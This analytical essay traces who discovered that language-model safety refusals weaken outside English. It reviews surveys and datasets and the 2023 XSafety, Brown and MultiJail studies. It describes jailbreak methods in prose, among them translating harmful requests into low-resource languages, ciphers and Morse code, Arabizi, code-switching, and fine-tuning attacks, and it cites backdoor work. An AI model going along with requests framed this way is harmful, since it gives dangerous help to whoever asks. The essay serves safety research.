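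It isn't clear which way this omission biases the result. Yong's team chose ACL venues because they believed these had the most linguistically diverse work. If they were right, adding the machine-learning conferences would make the field look even more English. The omission certainly makes the total too small. *SafetyPrompts*, by Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, reviewed 144 public datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models and found that only 68 (47%) had appeared at ACL venues. Another 33 had appeared at machine-learning conferences, and 28 only as preprints.

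A second weakness of the survey is that it searched for "safe" and "safety". Röttger and colleagues decided against a keyword search because many relevant datasets, such as collections of toxic conversations or tests of bias, may never use the word "safety". The survey would undercount work in other languages if researchers there more often describe their subject as hate speech or offensive language, but no one has checked whether they do.

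### Counts of datasets

The dataset review began with a website listing 44 datasets. Its authors advertised the site on Twitter and Reddit, received 51 more suggestions, and found the last 49 by following references. They stopped collecting datasets in December 2024.

Of the 144 datasets, 113 (78.5%) were entirely in English. Ten were only in Chinese, Arabic, Swedish, Hindi, Korean and French had one single-language dataset each, and the remaining 16 combined English with other languages. In the survey of papers, 77.5% were English-only. The similar results from two quite different methods are reassuring, though both methods probably favour work that circulates among English speakers. A Chinese dataset that nobody mentioned on Twitter or Reddit, or cited in another dataset paper, would be missing.

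Chinese looks less neglected in the count of datasets than in the count of papers. It accounts for 10 of the 15 datasets in a single language other than English, which doesn't fit well with the finding that researchers mostly study Chinese as one of many languages. Some work on Chinese alone may have been published outside the ACL venues.

The number of languages covered can also be misleading. One dataset includes text in 106 languages, but the text was automatically translated from English. The other 143 datasets together cover only 31 languages.

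### Three reviews from 2026

Later reviews concentrated on research beyond English. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) examined studies of many languages. Krasnodębska and Kusa, a co-author, also worked on the RefusEU training experiments. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) looked at how researchers build test sets, and *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) emphasized African languages.

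| Review | What it counted | Dates | English-only work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yong and colleagues | 218 papers | 2020–2024 | 169 |
| Röttger and colleagues | 144 datasets | 2018–2024 | 113 |
| Krasnodębska and colleagues | 43 studies | 2021–2025 | left out |
| Mustafa and Wu | 37 benchmarks | 2019–2026 | 2, kept for comparison |
| Lemofouet and colleagues | 50 studies | after 2020 | left out |

Only the first two can measure the share of research that is in English, and both stop at the end of 2024. The other three can't show whether that share has changed since, but they are more useful for comparing languages other than English with one another.

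Krasnodębska and colleagues found that research beyond English began to grow noticeably in late 2023. Chinese was the most common language, appearing in 22 datasets, followed by French with 19 and Italian with 18. About 90% of the datasets included at least one language from the best-resourced group in Joshi and colleagues' taxonomy, while only 8% included one from the group with almost no digital text. Even with English excluded, then, much of the attention goes to languages that already have plenty of data.

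The ranking is less reliable than it looks, partly because the team stopped screening at the tenth page of a Google Scholar search that returned about 2,500 results in May 2025. The team also says it excluded papers on only one language, but its chart includes ten single-language datasets, more than for any other number of languages, so it evidently applied the rule inconsistently. The rule would reduce the count for Chinese more than for most languages if Chinese has the most single-language datasets, as it did in the earlier dataset review.

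Mustafa and Wu found low-resource languages in 24 of their 37 benchmarks, and 16 benchmarks focused on them. Of the 37, 27 test safety and ten test general abilities, such as answering questions. Nine of the ten ability tests focused on low-resource languages, compared with seven of the 27 safety tests. Mustafa and Wu conclude that collecting original data in these languages is better established for testing abilities than for testing safety.

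This may be correct, but it is hard to tell from the tests they selected. They included the ability tests as models of good method, and most of those they chose were built for African, Indian or Latin American languages. The figure of nine out of ten therefore reflects that choice more than ability tests in general. The figure of seven out of 27 is better evidence, but those tests were also selected, so it does not represent the share of all safety tests.

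They also scored how well each benchmark represents its languages. Only five of the 27 safety tests systematically measured over-refusal, and 18 made no real allowance for dialects or for mixing languages in one message. The scores depend heavily on judgement. When Wu independently rescored 12 benchmarks, the two scorers gave exactly the same score 51% of the time (kappa 0.43). Agreement was among the weakest on whether the data came from native speakers. They later tightened the definitions.

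Counting benchmarks also gives an easy test the same weight as a hard one. Mustafa and Wu cite figures showing that ChatGPT gave unsafe replies to 1.6% of the prompts in the Chinese benchmark by Sun and colleagues, but to 53% of those in FLAMES, a Chinese benchmark of adversarial prompts.

Lemofouet and colleagues started with about 1,500 records from three databases. A program narrowed them to 242, Claude Sonnet selected 70, and the researchers read those and kept 50. They report that they also checked the papers Claude excluded and found none they needed. They name three benchmarks for African languages, including Faruna's test of Gemini, and one of them mainly tests truthfulness. From this they conclude that African languages have fewer safety benchmarks than languages of other regions.

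The conclusion is plausible, but the count of three is too low under a broader definition of safety. It excludes AfriHate, a hate speech dataset covering 15 African languages, although AfriHate has one of the three highest scores in Mustafa and Wu's review. There is a case for leaving it out, because a dataset for detecting hate speech on social media doesn't test whether a chatbot refuses harmful requests. But Yong's team included such work in their survey, so the totals from the two reviews can't be compared directly.

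### Languages studied and the people who study them

These counts classify research by the language studied, so if a team in Beijing tests a model only in English, its paper counts as English-only. The English-only share, 78% of papers and datasets, therefore doesn't indicate where the researchers work or who first noticed that refusals weaken in other languages.

Röttger and colleagues recorded authors' affiliations and found that the most prolific organisations were mostly American, which they suggest partly explains the dominance of English. But they don't report which organisations produced the datasets in other languages, so their figures aren't enough to test this explanation.

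Research published in languages other than English is also largely missing from these counts. Lemofouet and colleagues acknowledge that they reviewed only studies written in English, and the survey of papers relied on English search terms. A safety study in a Chinese-language journal would probably not appear in either, even if it was about Chinese.

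## Who put the problem on the agenda: dates, authors and citations

Dates, title pages and reference lists don't point to any one person or group as the first to notice that refusals weaken outside English. They are better evidence than counts of papers by language, which don't show who was first. Between March and October 2023, OpenAI and a company that rates news sites each published part of the findings, as did researchers in the United States, Hong Kong, mainland China and Singapore.

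### What "working outside English" can mean

The phrase can refer to the location of a researcher's institution, the languages the researcher speaks, the languages the research covers, or the language of the paper. These often don't match. Dahir, who tested small models in Somali, is a native speaker but published in English. The team that tested GPT-4 in Zulu and Hmong worked at Brown University in the United States.

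All three papers from October 2023 tested many languages but were written in English, so their teams count as working outside English only if we go by the languages they studied.

An institution's location is also a poor guide to the language people use there. English is an official language in both Hong Kong and Singapore, where two of the three teams had university members. A name doesn't establish someone's nationality or native language either. Unless researchers describe their own languages, a title page shows only where they work, so it can support a claim about Chinese institutions but not about Chinese people or people who think in Chinese.

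### OpenAI's footnote of March 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a system card, a report on the model's risks and how the company had tried to reduce them. In a footnote to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the company acknowledged that it had designed, built and tested its safety measures mostly in English and "with a US-centric point of view". Most of its pretraining and alignment data was in English too. It wrote that there was "some evidence" that the measures carried over to other languages, but that it had not tested this robustly. (OpenAI later revised the card, which now mentions its image generator DALL-E 3, so the March wording may have differed slightly.)

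The footnote was accurate. The Brown team later found that GPT-4 refused 96% of harmful requests in Chinese but only 17% in Zulu, so the safety measures carried over to some languages, and the lack of testing mattered.

But OpenAI's only example of a likely error was a system that labels harmless text as hateful because it misinterprets another language or culture. OpenAI didn't predict that GPT-4 would help with a crime in Zulu. A reader could have expected too much caution outside English instead of too little.

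OpenAI had already tested GPT-4 on exam questions translated into other languages and reported strong results. It also reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. If the footnote also applies to that figure, the figure mostly describes GPT-4's behavior in English. OpenAI therefore advertised the model's abilities in many languages without robustly testing its safety in them.

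### Two publications in April 2023

Macrina Wang's *ChatGPT-3.5 Generates More Disinformation in Chinese than in English* (26 April 2023) reported a small test by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. NewsGuard asked ChatGPT to write news articles promoting seven false claims about China, including one that the US government had staged the 2019 protests in Hong Kong. It made each request in English, simplified Chinese (used in mainland China) and traditional Chinese (used in Hong Kong and Taiwan).

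| Language of the request | Declined | Wrote the false article |
|---|---|---|
| English | 6 | 1 |
| Simplified Chinese | 0 | 7 |
| Traditional Chinese | 0 | 7 |

Seven requests are very few, but the result is unlikely to be luck. ChatGPT's behaviour changed on six of the seven claims between English and Chinese, each time from declining to complying. If a change in either direction were equally likely, all six would go the same way with a probability of

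$$2\times\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^6\approx 3\%$$

The results in the two Chinese scripts don't count as separate confirmations, since the scripts are two ways of writing much the same text. NewsGuard also pressed harder in English, with repeated attempts and leading questions, which makes the English refusals more convincing.

The choice of claims is a bigger problem. ChatGPT often refused in English because it recognized that a claim was false, and in one reply it explained that the Hong Kong protests were a genuine grassroots movement. Chinese web text probably repeats the official version of such events more often than English text does. ChatGPT's article in simplified Chinese about the detention of Uyghurs closely followed Beijing's position. The failures could therefore reflect the model's training data about China as much as a weakness in its safety training, and the test can't separate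 the two causes.

NewsGuard published a matched comparison of refusals in English and Chinese more than five months before the three October papers. It emailed OpenAI twice for comment and received no reply.

The other publication of that month was the Chinese safety benchmark by Sun and colleagues, which later supplied most of XSafety's prompts. Its funders included Chinese national science programmes and an institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Sun and colleagues tested models only in Chinese, so they could not have found a gap between Chinese and English. Their contribution was to publish an enlarged set of their prompts, including some additions that language models wrote.

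Wang and colleagues, the XSafety team, chose this benchmark partly because it covered many kinds of harm and its licence allowed changes. Work on Chinese alone was therefore important to one of the first comparisons across languages.

### Three papers in October 2023

The three papers that measured the gap on a larger scale appeared as preprints on arXiv within nine days of each other. The table gives the date each team first submitted its paper.

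| | XSafety | GPT-4 test | MultiJail |
|---|---|---|---|
| First submitted | 2 October | 3 October | 10 October |
| Team | Wang and colleagues | Yong and colleagues | Deng and colleagues |
| Institutions | Chinese University of Hong Kong (and its Shenzhen campus), Tencent AI Lab | Brown University | Alibaba's DAMO Academy in Singapore, Nanyang Technological University, Hupan Lab in Hangzhou, Chinese University of Hong Kong |
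| Prompts translated by | Google Translate, corrected by professionals | Google Translate | Native speakers |
| Replies translated by | Google Translate | Google Translate | Google Translate |

All three teams claimed to be first at something. Wang and colleagues called XSafety the first multilingual safety benchmark for language models, and Deng and colleagues wrote that MultiJail was, as far as they knew, the first multilingual jailbreak dataset. Yong and colleagues wrote that they had discovered the weakness. In a later version of their paper, they added that two other teams had published similar findings shortly after them. That is true of MultiJail, but the XSafety team submitted its paper a day before Yong and colleagues submitted theirs.

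A one-day lead doesn't show who had the idea first, but the papers contain better evidence of when the teams were working. Deng's team picked a jailbreak text by its popularity on a public website on 1 September, and Yong's team checked the same website on 12 September, so both were well into their experiments before any of the three papers appeared. Deng's team also needed 2,835 translations by native speakers, which it could hardly have arranged in the eight days after the XSafety preprint. The teams almost certainly reached the same finding independently.

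Yong and colleagues told OpenAI about their results before publishing. They described the method in full, arguing that it was so simple that people with bad intentions would "ultimately discover it."

### Outsiders to OpenAI, but not always to the industry

Of the October papers, the Brown paper can be described as academics checking up on companies, but XSafety and MultiJail both had authors at companies that develop language models. Five of the seven XSafety authors listed Tencent as an affiliation, three of them as interns, and three of the four MultiJail authors listed Alibaba.

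The XSafety team tested four models, none of them Tencent's own. Its results therefore exposed a weakness in other companies' products but did not show whether a Chinese developer's model would be less safe in English. This doesn't make the measurements wrong, and ChatGPT was the natural choice for testing a widely used model. But Tencent and Alibaba employees could study their American competitors' models without admitting a fault in their own products, while OpenAI's researchers could not study GPT-4 without that risk.

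### Twelve works and where they came from

Later citations give a broader view of who drew attention to the problem. In their 2025 survey, Yong and colleagues cite twelve works for the claim that commercial models are much less safe outside English. These include the three October papers and Shen and colleagues' training experiments on Llama 2.

Yoo, Yang and Lee (2024), in *Code-Switching Red-Teaming*, tested prompts that combined up to ten languages. Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, separated harms that people recognize everywhere from local ones. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024) is a collection of 425,000 text openings in 17 languages for testing whether a model continues them with abuse. *TuBA* (2024) is about how backdoors, hidden behaviours that an attacker plants through training data, spread from one language to others. *Towards Understanding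 the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks* (2024) is about undoing a model's safety training with further training.

Two of these works fit the claim poorly. Nigatu and Raji's 2024 study of Amharic is about harmful content on YouTube, not language models. *Jailbreaking LLMs with Arabic Transliteration and Arabizi* (2024) reports that the models it tested were safe in ordinary Arabic script and failed only when the Arabic was written in other ways. The twelfth work is a 2025 paper by Chan and colleagues on jailbreaking through simple conversation.

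| Institutions | Works |
|---|---|
| Chinese universities and companies | Wang and colleagues; Deng and colleagues, with a university in Singapore |
| American universities | Yong and colleagues (2023); Shen and colleagues |
| South Korean university and company | Yoo and colleagues |
| Cohere and its research lab | Aakanksha and colleagues |
| Not classified | *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks*; *Jailbreaking LLMs with Arabic Transliteration and Arabizi*; *PolygloToxicityPrompts*; *TuBA*; Nigatu and Raji; Chan and colleagues |

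Chinese institutions account for two of the six classified works, and so at least two of the twelve. Both are among the first three papers. Both count as Chinese regardless of how one classifies Hong Kong or Alibaba's Singapore office, because each title page also lists an institution in mainland China, in Shenzhen or Hangzhou.

On this evidence, Chinese institutions were prominent at the start, but "many" is a strong word for their share of the full list. The other classified works came from the United States, South Korea and the company Cohere. Shen's team worked at Johns Hopkins, the University of Pennsylvania and Ohio State.

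The list also reflects who compiled it. The survey's authors work at Brown University and Cohere's research lab. Yong co-wrote two of the twelve works, and three of the Cohere authors co-wrote another. Citing one's own relevant work is normal, but a team in Beijing or Seoul might have produced a different list. The list omits NewsGuard's test, which was earlier than all twelve, and the benchmark by Sun and colleagues, which didn't compare languages.

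### Who is cited in official and industry documents

The first version of OpenAI's card for GPT-4 came out before any of the twelve works, so it could not cite them. In the revised card, OpenAI thanks Shane Jones, a software engineer outside the company, for publicly identifying that GPT-4 sometimes let users generate images through Morse code prompts that it refused in English. This is also mismatched generalization, with a code in place of a language. In the footnote about other languages, OpenAI still describes its safety measures as not robustly tested, even though the revision probably came after the Brown team had contacted the company.

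Companies can act on research without citing it. According to the 2025 survey, Meta's report on Llama 3 gave red-teaming results for eight languages, six of them high-resource. This is more than the GPT-4 footnote gave, but the results don't show which papers, if any, led Meta to run the tests.

The July 2026 brief by the Frontier Model Forum, the association of leading developers, cites Shen and colleagues and the 2026 statistical study by Zhang and colleagues for its statement that safety can degrade outside English. It cites XSafety only for the point that most tests cover between 10 and 20 languages, and it doesn't cite the Brown paper or MultiJail. A reader who relied on its footnotes would date the discovery to 2024 and credit American universities.

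That would be a misreading, because there is good reason to prefer newer evidence in a brief about current models. Citations in such a brief show what its authors found useful, and often which papers they happened to know, so they are weak evidence of who influenced whom.

The Forum also reports that the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, a review of research on the risks of advanced AI, names multilingual safety as an underdeveloped research area. The 2025 survey had cited the previous edition among works raising questions about who benefits from AI and who bears its risks. The subject had reached the reports by then, but this doesn't show whose work brought it there. The Forum also mentions the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which lists multilingual safety as a shared international priority. Together with the joint tests led by Singapore's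 AI safety institute, this suggests that Singapore helped put the problem on the agenda of governments.

Researchers have also kept using the tests that the 2023 teams made, which is arguably a better sign of influence than a citation. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues reran MultiJail and XSafety, both made by teams with Chinese affiliations, on dozens of model configurations. The American team, at Brown, used an existing English test set and produced no human-checked set of prompts, but its 79% figure is the one that others repeat.

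### Did outsiders discover the problem?

The argument for crediting outsiders with the discovery is that they published the first measurements. OpenAI's footnote gives no refusal rate for any language, and its only example of an error is a safeguard being too strict rather than too weak. Readers could not have learned from it that GPT-4 would comply with about half of a set of harmful requests in Zulu.

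Both October teams were testing something that OpenAI had said it hadn't tested properly. Wang and colleagues cite OpenAI for the point that safety research had focused on English, and they set out to test whether other languages could get past safety training done mainly in English. The version of their study in *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2024) also repeats, almost word for word, OpenAI's statement that there is "some evidence" that English safety training can carry over to other languages. Deng and colleagues took the prompts for their first trial, in 30 languages, from OpenAI's report on GPT-4.

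It is more accurate to say that developers knew of the gap in their testing and outsiders measured its consequences. This fits the dates and what OpenAI had written a year earlier about InstructGPT, which it trained on almost entirely English data, hoping that good behaviour would transfer to other languages.

The footnote shows that OpenAI knew its tests were incomplete, but not that it knew GPT-4 was unsafe in Zulu or Bengali. The phrase "some evidence" of transfer suggests that the company was fairly optimistic. OpenAI may have had unpublished internal results, but without them there is no basis for accusing it of hiding a known failure. By late April it had NewsGuard's emails about failures in Chinese, and by early October it had the Brown team's results.

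The outsiders published rates and prompt sets, which let people repeat the test on the next model. The footnote's single sentence about incomplete testing gave other companies nothing to compare themselves with and gave Bengali speakers no idea of the risk. In that sense the outsiders put the problem on the agenda, even if they weren't the first to suspect it.

### Would jailbreak research soon have found it anyway?

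By the summer of 2023, trying an ordinary foreign language was an obvious next step for jailbreak researchers. Wei and colleagues had explained mismatched generalization and shown that GPT-4 followed harmful instructions written in an encoding of English. Yong and colleagues list earlier attacks that mixed languages in one prompt or used Morse code, made-up ciphers, or word games such as Pig Latin.

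Testing safety in other languages was cheap. The Brown team paid Google two cents per 1,000 characters of translation. If the 520 harmful requests averaged 100 characters each, translating them all into 12 languages would have cost about 12 dollars, plus the cost of translating the replies back. Anyone with an account could use OpenAI's models, and other researchers were already testing ChatGPT's abilities in dozens of languages, so a safety test could be run in the same way.

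The papers appeared within days of each other, which is strong evidence that no single team was necessary to expose the problem. Without the two papers that had Chinese affiliations, the Brown paper would still have reported it on 3 October, one day after XSafety did. If only MultiJail had been published, the problem would have been reported eight days later than it was.

The preprint dates make the teams' work look a little more simultaneous than it may have been. Preprints often cluster around conference deadlines, and ICLR, which later accepted MultiJail, had its deadline in late September. The teams could have started months apart and finished at about the same time. But all three tested June 2023 versions of OpenAI's models, so they must have run those tests within about four months of one another, which is still remarkably close for a finding that nobody had published on this scale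 before.

The three papers are weaker evidence that jailbreak research in general would have found the problem, because all three teams were interested in languages, which may be why they found it. The XSafety team discussed earlier studies of ChatGPT's translation and its abilities in other languages, and didn't present its work mainly as an attack. A researcher who thought only about English jailbreaks could have kept inventing ciphers for some time without testing other languages. After OpenAI published its footnote in March, more than six months passed before anyone followed it up with a large test.

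The general approach would also have missed some problems. It finds languages in which a model complies with familiar requests, such as the instructions in AdvBench, but it doesn't produce the Chinese wordings that crowd-workers wrote for Sun and colleagues, or the fake shopping notices in the later Taiwanese benchmark. The gap would almost certainly have become public by the end of 2023 whichever of these teams had worked on it, but what researchers measured next depended more on who they were.

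### What language skills contributed

Finding the gap took little knowledge of other languages. The Brown team used Google Translate for every prompt and reply, so its members didn't need to read Zulu, Hmong or Guarani. All three teams judged the replies in English translation, so people who knew only English could have judged them.

The other two teams did use people who knew the languages to prepare their prompts. Wang and colleagues paid a commercial company $3,000 for two rounds of correction by professional translators. That is about 12 cents per translation, since each of the 2,800 prompts had nine translations. Deng and colleagues had native speakers translate their prompts, though machine translation gave them much the same result. Better translations made the results more trustworthy but didn't change the main finding.

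We cannot infer the researchers' own languages from these skills in either study, because both teams recruited their translators. A laboratory in London could have hired the same company. The XSafety team's use of the Chinese benchmark does show that it knew about Chinese-language safety data and thought it worth translating, when most such data went in the other direction.

NewsGuard's test depended more on being able to read the language. In one traditional Chinese reply, ChatGPT attributed a statement to Hua Chunying, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, but NewsGuard found no record that she had made it. Translation software would have translated the quotation, but checking it required someone who knew who Hua was and where to look for her statements.

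Familiarity with a language matters most when people write it differently from a translation program. Many Arabic speakers write in Latin letters and numerals, a style known as Arabizi, mainly on social media and in chats. *Jailbreaking LLMs with Arabic Transliteration and Arabizi* found models safe in standard Arabic script but vulnerable in Arabizi and in a more formal transliteration. A test that used only Google Translate would have missed the problem because every prompt would have been in the standard script.

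Yoo and colleagues, at two South Korean institutions, likewise started from the habit of switching between languages in conversation. Their mixed-language prompts succeeded 46.7% more often than standard attacks in English. However, their method generated the prompts automatically and combined up to ten languages. Few people speak that many, so the result is better evidence about deliberate attacks than about the risk to bilingual users.
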